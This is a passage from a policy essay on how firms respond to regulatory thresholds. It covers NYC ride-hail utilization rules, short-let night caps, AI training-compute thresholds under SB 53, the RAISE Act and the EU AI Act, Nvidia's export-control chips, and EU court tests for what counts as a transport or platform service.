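The new rule also restricts lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before refusing access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for at least 16 hours. Each failure carries a $500 fine. If the TLC counts every driver separately, shutting out 10,000 drivers without notice would cost $5 million. Companies must also report when they stop a driver from logging in and why, and "supply management" is now one of the reasons they can give. These reports will record lockout time that was previously missing from the data.

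A company can still lock drivers out if it gives notice, and it needs no notice for drivers who break policies it writes itself, for example by refusing too many trips. The Taxi Workers Alliance warned that without a scheduled review, companies could take on too many drivers and pay nothing for the extra idle time. Uber objected that the TLC could now revise the rate whenever it liked, using a period it had not announced in advance. That uncertainty is probably useful, because a company cannot easily manipulate its figures if it does not know which months will count.

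Data since the repair are encouraging but thin. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) describes lockouts in the past tense. Uber and Lyft trips rose 4.9 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Drivers' median weekly earnings before expenses ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400, in line with levels since 2021 apart from a modest rise. The review gives no utilization rate, so it cannot show whether drivers are busier. AutoMarketplace's *NYC TLC Market Update* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the time-based rate "remains solid". By December Uber was again admitting drivers from a waiting list of about 10,000, according to the newsletter's *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (2025), which will test the union's warning about over-hiring.

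### Night caps

Several European cities limit how many nights a year residents can rent out their whole home to visitors. London allows 90 nights in a calendar year, and owners need planning permission to exceed that. Amsterdam cut its limit from 60 nights to 30 in 2019, and Paris cut its limit for main residences from 120 to 90 at the start of 2025.

These caps apply to the home, so nights booked through different websites count towards the same total, but each platform sees only its own bookings. A host in London can take 90 nights of bookings on Airbnb and then continue on another site. A host can also delete a listing and create a new one for the same flat, with different photographs or under another person's account, and the platform's count may restart. Both methods break the law if the total passes the cap, but they work because the city cannot easily see that total.

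Airbnb itself began enforcing the caps in London and Amsterdam in January 2017. Its software closed a whole-home listing's calendar once the listing reached the limit, unless the host had permission to rent for longer. This stopped the simplest breach, in which a host just keeps accepting bookings, so the cities did not have to catch each one. Hosts could still move to another platform.

Many homes still appear to have exceeded the limit. In the best-known estimate, the Greater London Authority, the city's regional government, estimated in 2020 that around 11,000 whole-home listings on Airbnb, nearly a quarter of the total, were occupied for more than 90 nights a year. The figures dated from 2019, two years after the automatic block began. The estimate is indirect, since researchers usually infer occupancy from the number of guest reviews, using assumptions about how many guests leave one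 and how long they stay. Some of the homes may also have had permission to exceed the limit. Airbnb, which has the exact number of nights booked through its site, has long disputed estimates of this kind.

Bunching at 90 nights in Airbnb's data would not show whether the cap works. Airbnb's software stops bookings at 90 nights, so its data should show a cluster there even if hosts fill the same flats through other sites for the rest of the year. A researcher would need to match each home across all the platforms, and the published evidence on nights per home is too thin to show how many hosts comply. Some cities now require a registration number for each home, which makes matching easier, and New York's Local Law 18 also bars platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts.

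### Who controls the number

A numerical limit is easiest to game when the regulated company controls both the quantity and the record of it. Uber and Lyft decided how many drivers could log in, and their apps produced the data from which the TLC calculated the utilization rate. In September 2024 Lander asked the TLC for the raw trip data and for any methods it used to check the companies' figures (New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024)). Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the problem, because accurate logs could still leave out the hours when drivers wanted to work but could not log in.

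In home-sharing, hosts control how many nights they rent, and the record of those nights is split between platforms. Airbnb's block on bookings over the limit worked only where Airbnb held the record.

New York's cap on for-hire vehicles, introduced in 2018, has been much harder to game. The TLC issues every licence and keeps the register, so a company cannot add a car by changing its software. In February 2026 there were 103,618 licensed vehicles, 14 per cent fewer than in August 2019. However, Uber now forwards many ride requests to yellow taxis, which do not count towards the cap. It forwarded more than 800,000 in Manhattan in a single recent month. In 2024 the TLC had no minimum pay rule for trips booked this way. The forwarding is not necessarily arbitrage, because Uber may have other motives. Taxis pay half the congestion toll per trip and give it more cars to offer.

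An AI developer under a compute threshold is in a position more like Uber's under the pay formula than Uber's under the vehicle cap. The developer decides how long a training run lasts, and its own logs are usually the most complete record of the compute used. A threshold also depends on a rule about what to include, like the TLC's definition of working time, and a developer could leave compute out of the total without entering a false figure.

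## Compute thresholds

Uber could raise its utilization rate within hours by logging drivers out of its app. An AI developer has less freedom to change its FLOP count. It can train less, which usually means a worse model. It can also look for methods that reach the same capability with less training compute, or leave some compute out of the total, but whether either helps depends on how each law counts compute.

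### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether a threshold should rest on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that also uses 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model.

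The law-review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains why lawmakers keep choosing compute as a measure. Training a leading model requires a great deal of it. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Because that much compute is expensive, universities and small companies also stay below the threshold without needing a special exemption.

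Compute also tracks ability, at least roughly. Researchers measure a model's error in predicting text as its "loss", and loss falls predictably as training compute, C, rises. Pistillo and Villalobos use a simple version of this scaling law:

loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

By that formula, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 29 per cent. A model's practical abilities improve less evenly. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the score jumped only when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article therefore recommends using a threshold to select models for closer examination, not to measure danger.

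Critics mostly object that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. The article cites research in which these improvements were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about six times a year. The compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in 30 months at the slower rate and in about 15 months at the faster one. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so on the faster estimate a developer could match that month's 10^26 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

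Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, because it lets more companies reach a fixed threshold. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on California's plans, warned that a threshold with no way to update it could cover too much or too little.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), policy analyst Dean Ball argued that many laws depend on a company's size, which companies generally want to increase, while compute is a cost they want to cut whether or not a law mentions it. A threshold can therefore miss a strong model, as with the email company's, even though nobody tried to avoid the threshold.

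### Four gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that make a model more capable without raising its official training compute, and test them against the executive order, the AI Act and SB 1047. Lawmakers have since closed some of the gaps.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on specialised data. A developer could train a model to just below the compute threshold, then fine-tune it until the total exceeds the threshold. The executive order did not address this, and researchers usually counted only the final pretraining run. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. On their formula, 14.4 per cent more compute lowers the loss by 2 per cent, the smallest change that can be distinguished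 from random variation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so the rule would not affect the 80,000 or more modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

The paper misapplies this rule, though. It concludes that an American threshold with the rule would cover models trained on 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but adding 15 per cent to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. A model would need about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP of original training for a 15 per cent addition to bring it to 10^26.

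SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It has no 15 per cent allowance. New York adopted much the same definition when it amended the RAISE Act. Counting later training matters more now than it would have in 2023. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

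Recital 111 of the EU AI Act goes further, counting the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including generating synthetic data (training data written by another model). Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything its provider adds later, even after release, is part of the same model.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original carries systemic risk. The rule spares thousands of small businesses from becoming providers, but it is loose, because on Pistillo and Villalobos's formula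 a third more compute lowers the loss by about 4 per cent, twice the change they treat as detectable.

The second technique is distillation. A large "teacher" model produces examples, and the developer trains a smaller "student" on them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related methods can reduce compute up to tenfold, but several of their examples compare the size of teacher and student without showing that the two perform equally well. In the comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

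A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only the student. In California, the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, and large frontier developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The student would need no transparency report if its own training stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

Generating the examples can take more compute than training on them. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much compute as running the same model over it once. If the teacher is ten times the student's size and writes all of the student's training data, generating that data takes about ten units of compute for every three used to train the student. A student trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then need another 10^26 for its data. The EU counts both, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26. California's list omits synthetic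 data, so a developer could argue that its count is 3 × 10^25. New York's original act covered a model distilled from a covered one if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendment dropped that clause.

In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parts to a trained model and then trains the enlarged model, which learns faster than one built from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos found savings of 20 to 76 per cent in published experiments. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the small model and 7 × 10^25 on the enlarged one. Each run is below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 treats the second as a modification of a "preceding" model and adds the two, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The EU also adds them.

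No law counts the compute a developer saves by expanding a model. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the US threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25, to account for this saving. But the adjustment would depend on a number nobody has measured, and the main advantage of using compute is that it can be measured.

The last technique is to spend more compute when someone uses the model, such as by letting it work on a problem for longer or try many answers and pick the best. A model trained on 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, which is roughly a word. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much improves the model about as much as training it with 100 times more compute. In mathematics and coding, larger gains are possible, but matching a given increase in training compute takes a larger increase in compute during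 use.

They suggest that the expense may discourage developers from relying on this, which is true for a mass-market service but not for a single important question. At a thousand times the normal compute, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^17 FLOP and costs around 20 cents at the mid-2026 rental prices used earlier. A billion such answers a day would cost about $200 million. None of the laws counts this compute, and adding it would be hard because users can choose how long a model works after the developer has finished training it.

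| Technique | Effect, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimate it | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New abilities once it passes about 15% of the original compute | Count all of it | Counts all of it for the provider; an outside company becomes a provider above one third |
| Distillation | Up to 10 times less training compute | Count the student's training; silent on the teacher's examples | Counts the student's training and the generation of its data |
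| Model expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Count both stages, ignore the saving | Counts both stages, ignores the saving |
| More compute in use | About 100 times less training compute | Do not count it | Does not count it |

### One model under each law

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for later training, most of it reinforcement learning. SB 1047 would not have covered this model, because pretraining used less than 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53 both stages count, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model qualifies as a frontier model, as it does under New York's act as amended. In the EU, the model passes the 10^25 threshold an eighth of the way through pretraining, which is day 18 on the 16,000-chip cluster described earlier. The duty to notify the Commission can start before then.

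The American answer changes if one company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it openly, and another uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further. The second company has used half of the original compute, which is more than a third, so in the EU it becomes the provider of the modified model. SB 53, however, defines a frontier developer as someone who has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On that wording, the model is a frontier model in California, but neither company is a frontier developer.

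The kind of later work matters too. If 2.5 × 10^25 of the 4 × 10^25 operations were used to generate synthetic data, the total under a narrow reading of SB 53 is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

Developers also reuse old models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining earlier models instead of always starting from scratch. SB 53 would add the compute from each continuation to the earlier total, so a series of updates could cross the threshold even if no single run did. A developer would have to present an update as a new model to keep its count low, but present a new model as an update to avoid a transparency report, and it could not easily claim both.

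Even the unit of measurement leaves developers some room. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without fixing their precision, and chips do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov estimates that halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, and multiplies it by 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Two developers could therefore use the same hardware for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two or more. The EU guidelines also accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10.4 × 10^24.

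Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't change these totals, because the laws count compute per model, but it can make the total harder for an outsider to check.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The figure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer that was mainly a reply to OpenAI's proposal to pace development by pretraining loss. According to a LessWrong thread, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same on social media and added that the total includes training after pretraining.

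The counterfactual test suggests that the reason is efficiency. A cheaper run saves Anthropic money with or without a law, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to fast progress in algorithms. The pattern also began before SB 53 existed. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison.

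Anthropic's lobbying supports the same conclusion. McCandlish said that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, a figure now in dispute in a federal bill. He expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient (the Chinese news site IT之家 reported his remarks). A company shrinking its training runs to escape SB 53 would have little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower. One piece of evidence against this conclusion is that Anthropic told Mollick in 2025 that future models would be much bigger, yet most of its 2026 models were below SB 53's threshold. Only its planning documents could show whether the law played any part.

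SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, however capable the model is and whatever the developer's reason for staying under the threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

Anthropic may still be a frontier developer. Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. One such model is enough to bring a company under the law, but the duties then apply mainly to the models above the threshold. Kaplan expects the gap to widen. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In that case SB 53 would cover none of the strongest new models, even though their developers would far exceed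 its revenue threshold.

The California Department of Technology's first yearly review, due by 1 January 2027, gives the state an early chance to respond. One of the review's criteria is that outsiders can verify who is covered, and Anthropic's disclosure shows how badly the present definition meets it. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* instead underestimated training compute, placing the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, although Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 FLOP.

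The definition will matter more if the duties grow. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards, which would raise B, the burden of being above the threshold.

### Looking for bunching

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI models bunch just below compute thresholds. Epoch AI's database, the main public record of training compute, shows little sign that developers avoided the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos used the database at the end of 2024 to count about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch's count above 10^25 had passed 30. Developers therefore kept crossing the EU threshold after the AI Act became law, though its duties for these models began only in August 2025.

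A test at 10^26 FLOP would need accurate compute figures for models near the threshold. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware time and assumed higher-precision numbers, which cut the FLOP count to about a quarter. This moved the models from about three times the threshold to below it, though only an outsider's assumptions had changed.

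Firms' responses to thresholds are easier to observe with chips, because manufacturers publish their specifications. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, which avoids the precision problem in SB 53. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

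Within weeks Nvidia confirmed that it was making the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second, and said openly that the chip met the government's test. The H800 followed in 2023. It kept the processing power of the newer H100, more than three times the limit, and again only the links were slower. This is the closest confirmed case of a company designing a product to fit a compute limit. It passes every part of the arbitrage test because the chips complied with the rule, kept most of the capability it was meant to withhold, and would not have existed without it.

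The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described in its technical report how its engineers worked around the chips' slower links.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links between chips, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. These changes stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed new chips to stay under the new thresholds.

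| Chip | Limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) and H800 (2023) | Links of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card (2023) | Score of 4,800 | About 4,700 |
| H20 (2024) | Score of 2,400 | 2,368 |

Two of these products are within about 2 per cent of a threshold, the pattern expected from bunching when the figures are public. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. The rule did not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

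The US government began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Within months the Trump administration agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering exports of the far more powerful H200 case by case.

Nvidia lost access to a market worth billions of dollars a year for any chip over the export threshold, so its behaviour is better evidence of how developers would act under an approval rule like the MONITOR Act than under SB 53. Although every chip specification was public, the Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that the A800 used and about 18 months to restrict the H20. A regulator that has to estimate training compute from outside would probably take longer.

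### Remedies

California could count more of the compute. It could include synthetic data, as the EU does, and cover models distilled from covered ones, as New York's original act did. The legislature could also make a company that modifies another's model responsible for the combined total, perhaps with an allowance like the EU's one third. These changes would close the gaps in the worked example but would not affect the Claude models, whose totals already include later training.

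Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP is defensible and would catch some of those models. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress. It would also cover more companies, since a 10^25 FLOP run costs only about $21 million at mid-2026 prices, though SB 53's revenue threshold would still spare smaller firms the heavier duties. Ball predicted in 2024 that a fixed threshold of 10^26 would come to cover much of the industry. So far the opposite has happened at Anthropic, whose frontier models have dropped below it.

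Lawmakers could instead let the threshold change with the technology. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That wording, which the legislature dropped, would probably have covered the strongest Claude models of 2026. Its drawback is that a developer would have to predict a model's performance before training it, whereas compute is appealing as a measure because the developer knows in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

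The EU treats compute only as a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A developer that trims a training run to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore gains much less than it would in California, where a model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside the law. This safeguard works only if the Commission notices a strong model below the threshold and gathers enough evidence to designate it, and it can't rely on the provider to volunteer the information. Reports from cloud companies and chip sellers could help.

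Another option is to apply the threshold to the company instead of the model. Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds in 2024, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 imposing duties on companies based on their total spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

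Anthropic's spending shows why this threshold would be harder to evade. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for nearly fifty training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of that money goes to serving customers and to experiments, which make each final run cheaper. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A developer can halve the compute in its final run and lose nothing, but it would lose its lead if it halved its research budget, so K in the earlier inequality becomes very large.

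A company threshold also covers models that a developer keeps for its own use, and auditors already check the spending of listed companies. It would miss a small firm that distils a strong model cheaply, so a legislature might keep a compute threshold for such firms. A company threshold would also need rules on what to count, because a developer close to it would have good reason to pay a partner to do the training or to record research compute as the cost of running a product.

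## What counts as a transport company, a frontier model or a developer

A company that pays a partner to train its model may also argue that the partner is the developer, which disputes a definition rather than a number. Uber made a similar argument for years when it told regulators that it was a technology company, not a transport company, and Airbnb said much the same about lodging. Both arguments reached the EU's highest court, where only Airbnb's succeeded.

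### Uber, Airbnb and "decisive influence"

EU law protects "information society services", meaning services sold at a distance, electronically and at the customer's request. A member state may restrict such a service from another member state only under narrow conditions, which include notifying the European Commission. Transport services have no such protection. Uber served Spain through a Dutch company, so if its app had counted as an information society service, Barcelona would have struggled to demand taxi licences.

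A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued in October 2014 over Uber's service with amateur drivers in their own cars. In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the app was part of an overall service whose main component was transport, so each member state could regulate it. The judges agreed with Uber that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle separate from driving, and by itself would normally qualify for protection. But they found that without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have taken them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and could exclude drivers for poor cars or conduct.

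The Airbnb case began with a complaint from a French tourism association. Prosecutors charged the company with acting as an estate agent without the licence that France's Hoguet Law requires. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Airbnb did provide an information society service (*France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence*, 2019). Taylor Wessing's *Traveltech and the country or origin principle* and the news site EUbusiness explain the court's reasons, which follow the same test.

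| Question | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Would people offer the service without the platform? | Not these amateur drivers | Yes, through estate agents, classified adverts and property websites |
| Who sets the price? | Uber sets at least the maximum fare | Hosts; Airbnb offers an estimate but no cap |
| Who chooses the suppliers? | Uber selects drivers and can exclude them | Airbnb does not select hosts or homes |
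| Who handles payment? | Uber | Airbnb, as an extra service |

Uber and Airbnb differed in how much they controlled prices and the selection of providers, not in whether they handled the customer's money, which both did. That control is a matter of degree, since Airbnb also suggests prices and removes hosts who break its rules. In 2020 the same court applied the test to Star Taxi App, a Romanian app that found customers for licensed taxi drivers. The court ruled for the app, which neither set fares nor controlled the drivers.

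Airbnb won on the narrow ground that France had never notified the Commission or Ireland, where Airbnb is based, of the Hoguet Law, which is older than the EU rule on notification (Elvinger Hoss' *E-Commerce Directive*). The judges did not decide whether Airbnb's work resembles an estate agent's.

A test of control is hard to get around without hurting the business. Uber could have become more like Airbnb by letting drivers set their own fares and accepting any driver who applied, but it would have lost the predictable prices and quality that attracted passengers, so K in the earlier inequality is large. The test is also slow to apply. Uber had already suspended its amateur service in Spain at the end of 2014, three years before the ruling.

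### California's new category

California's Public Utilities Commission licenses limousines and other pre-booked cars, while cities license taxis. The commission sent cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations to Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, SideCar, then let them operate under settlements while it wrote new rules. Its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected the claim that these companies were "nothing more than an application on smart phones".

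Uber had argued that it was like Google, which did not become an energy utility by offering an app that showed households their electricity use. The commissioners replied that Google took no money from those households, whereas Uber collected the fare and kept a share. Lyft and SideCar argued that passengers only made voluntary donations. In response, the commissioners cited their 1965 ruling that a skating rink owner's free rides for customers counted as paid transport because the rides would bring him business.

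After establishing that they could regulate the companies, the commissioners created a new category, the "transportation network company", rather than applying the limousine rules unchanged. A transportation network company uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles and is not allowed to own vehicles itself.

The state imposed substantial requirements on companies in the new category. Each company needed a permit and at least $1 million of insurance per incident, and it could not use its terms of service to escape the insurance duty. It had to check drivers' criminal and driving records, train them, and make sure each car passed a 19-point inspection. It also had to open its records to the Commission, report every year where drivers had refused requests, and pay fees of a third of one per cent of its California revenue.

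In return, the state accepted amateur drivers in their own cars, with no limit on their number and no control over fares. Companies could inspect the cars themselves and file most reports confidentially. Cities also lost their say, because the companies now belonged to a class that the state regulated.

California's largest concession may have been how it interpreted the word "prearranged." Taxis could pick people up on the street, while limousines could carry only passengers who had prearranged the ride. Washington State required at least 15 minutes' notice, and an international association of transport regulators had proposed 30. California set no minimum, so a passenger who entered a location in an app had prearranged the ride, even if the car came within minutes. The vote to adopt California's rules was unanimous, according to The Next Web's *California becomes first state to regulate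 ride-sharing services* (2013), and Uber had already welcomed the proposed rules in *CPUC proposed decision paves path forward*.

The new definitions soon led to new disputes. The insurance had to apply while drivers were "providing TNC services". On 31 December 2013 a driver who was logged in to Uber's app but had no passenger killed a six-year-old girl, Sofia Liu, in San Francisco, and Uber said he had not been providing its service. The legislature responded in 2014 by requiring cover from the moment a driver logs in. In 2016 the Commission had to interpret a new statutory definition of "personal vehicle" (California Public Utilities Commission's *Proposed Decision for Phase III. A* (2016)).

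Uber also placed its permit in a subsidiary, Rasier-CA. The Commission found Rasier-CA in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision (California Public Utilities Commission's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016)) and fined it $7.6 million. In its *Decision on Phase III.B. Tracks II and IV Issues*, the Commission later had to consider whether Uber itself was a transportation network company. The category still helped the state enforce its rules, because a company that had accepted a permit could no longer claim that the Commission had no authority over it.

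### The words in AI law

"Frontier developer" is a new category of the same kind, and its definition depends on several other terms that a company can interpret in its own favour. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the EU AI Act. Illinois's definitions of covered models and companies are materially identical to California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

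| Question | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does an update need a new report? | When it is a "substantially modified version", by a test in the large developer's own framework | Same | The provider's later changes belong to the same model, so its duties continue |
| Who is the developer? | Whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model | Same, including a group "acting in concert" | Whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it "under its own name or trademark" |
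| Whose revenue counts? | The developer's "together with its affiliates" | Same | No revenue test |
| Does internal use count? | Not as deployment; large developers report on it confidentially | Same, but large developers must also register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a model | Not for "purely internal processes", with conditions |
| Are open-weight models exempt? | No | No | From some duties, but not if they carry systemic risk |
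| Is research exempt? | Only access for "developing or evaluating" the model | Same, plus academic research at the state's universities | Models built for the "sole purpose" of scientific research |

The rule on updates gives developers the most discretion. A large developer in California must explain in its published framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It faces a penalty of up to $1 million for violating the framework, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. A precise test would therefore make it hard to pass off a much stronger model as a minor update, but the law does not require one. A framework that lets the company's safety staff decide case by case would rule out very little. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework.

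The word "initiated" covers a company that hires a partner to do its training, since the company started the run even if someone else operated the chips. The EU reaches the same result by covering anyone who has a model developed and sells it as their own. Two companies could also split the work, with one pretraining a model and the other finishing it, so that neither is above the compute line. If they planned this together, New York could treat them as a single "person", because its definition includes a group acting in concert. SB 53's own list of definitions has no equivalent. Neither state's law would cover a company that finished an openly released model without such an agreement.

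Changes of ownership are harder to cover. In an ordinary merger the surviving company inherits the other's legal obligations, but a company that buys only the weights has not trained the model or initiated its training, so under SB 53's wording it is not the model's frontier developer. New York requires a fresh disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", but this duty applies to large frontier developers, and a buyer that has never trained a frontier model may not be one. Licensing is better covered, because a developer that gives another company its weights to use, modify or copy is deploying the model and must publish a transparency report by the time it does so.

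AI companies already make deals that transfer much of a business without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection continued as a separate company. Britain's competition regulator considered what had been transferred and decided that the deal counted as a merger, but cleared it. Under SB 53, a similar deal would leave the original company as the developer of its existing model, while the people able to judge that model's risks worked elsewhere.

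The affiliate rule is stronger because it depends on control. Alphabet's revenue counts towards Google DeepMind's total, for example, but a minority investor's normally would not. SB 53 does not define "control", but its wording closely follows American securities rules, which define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a parent that sold 60 per cent of its AI subsidiary but kept a contractual right to direct its research would probably still be an affiliate.

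The $500 million revenue test still has gaps. It counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Sales through a partner may also count for less. If an independent cloud company sold $1.5 billion of access to a model and paid the developer 30 per cent, the developer might record only $450 million in revenue. Whether it could do so would depend on accounting rules for deciding which company is selling to the customer, and control is one factor in that decision.

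Exemptions for open models and academic research do little for developers above the thresholds. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights and mentions the open-source community only as one of the groups the state must hear from in its yearly review. The EU excuses open-source providers from some documentation, but not for models with systemic-risk status. New York exempts universities only to the extent that they are doing academic research, so a campus laboratory could not easily use the exemption to shelter a commercial model.

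Research matters more in the definition of "deploy". The state laws do not count it as deployment when a developer gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version the Senate passed, adds "researching" to those purposes. Developers need an exception like this so that outside testers can examine a model before release, but a developer could also describe an early public release as a test.

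### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Such descriptions mattered in two releases in spring 2025, before any of these laws applied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to paying software developers on 14 April without a system card, the safety testing report it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. But OpenAI reported that it scored 54.6 per cent on a standard coding test, against 33.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o.

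OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with its own best model. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in May that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, a reasoning model released two days after it, and did not introduce new ways of interacting with AI. That is a reasonable ground for running fewer tests but a poor one for publishing none of the results. OpenAI partly conceded this the same month, when it opened a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1.

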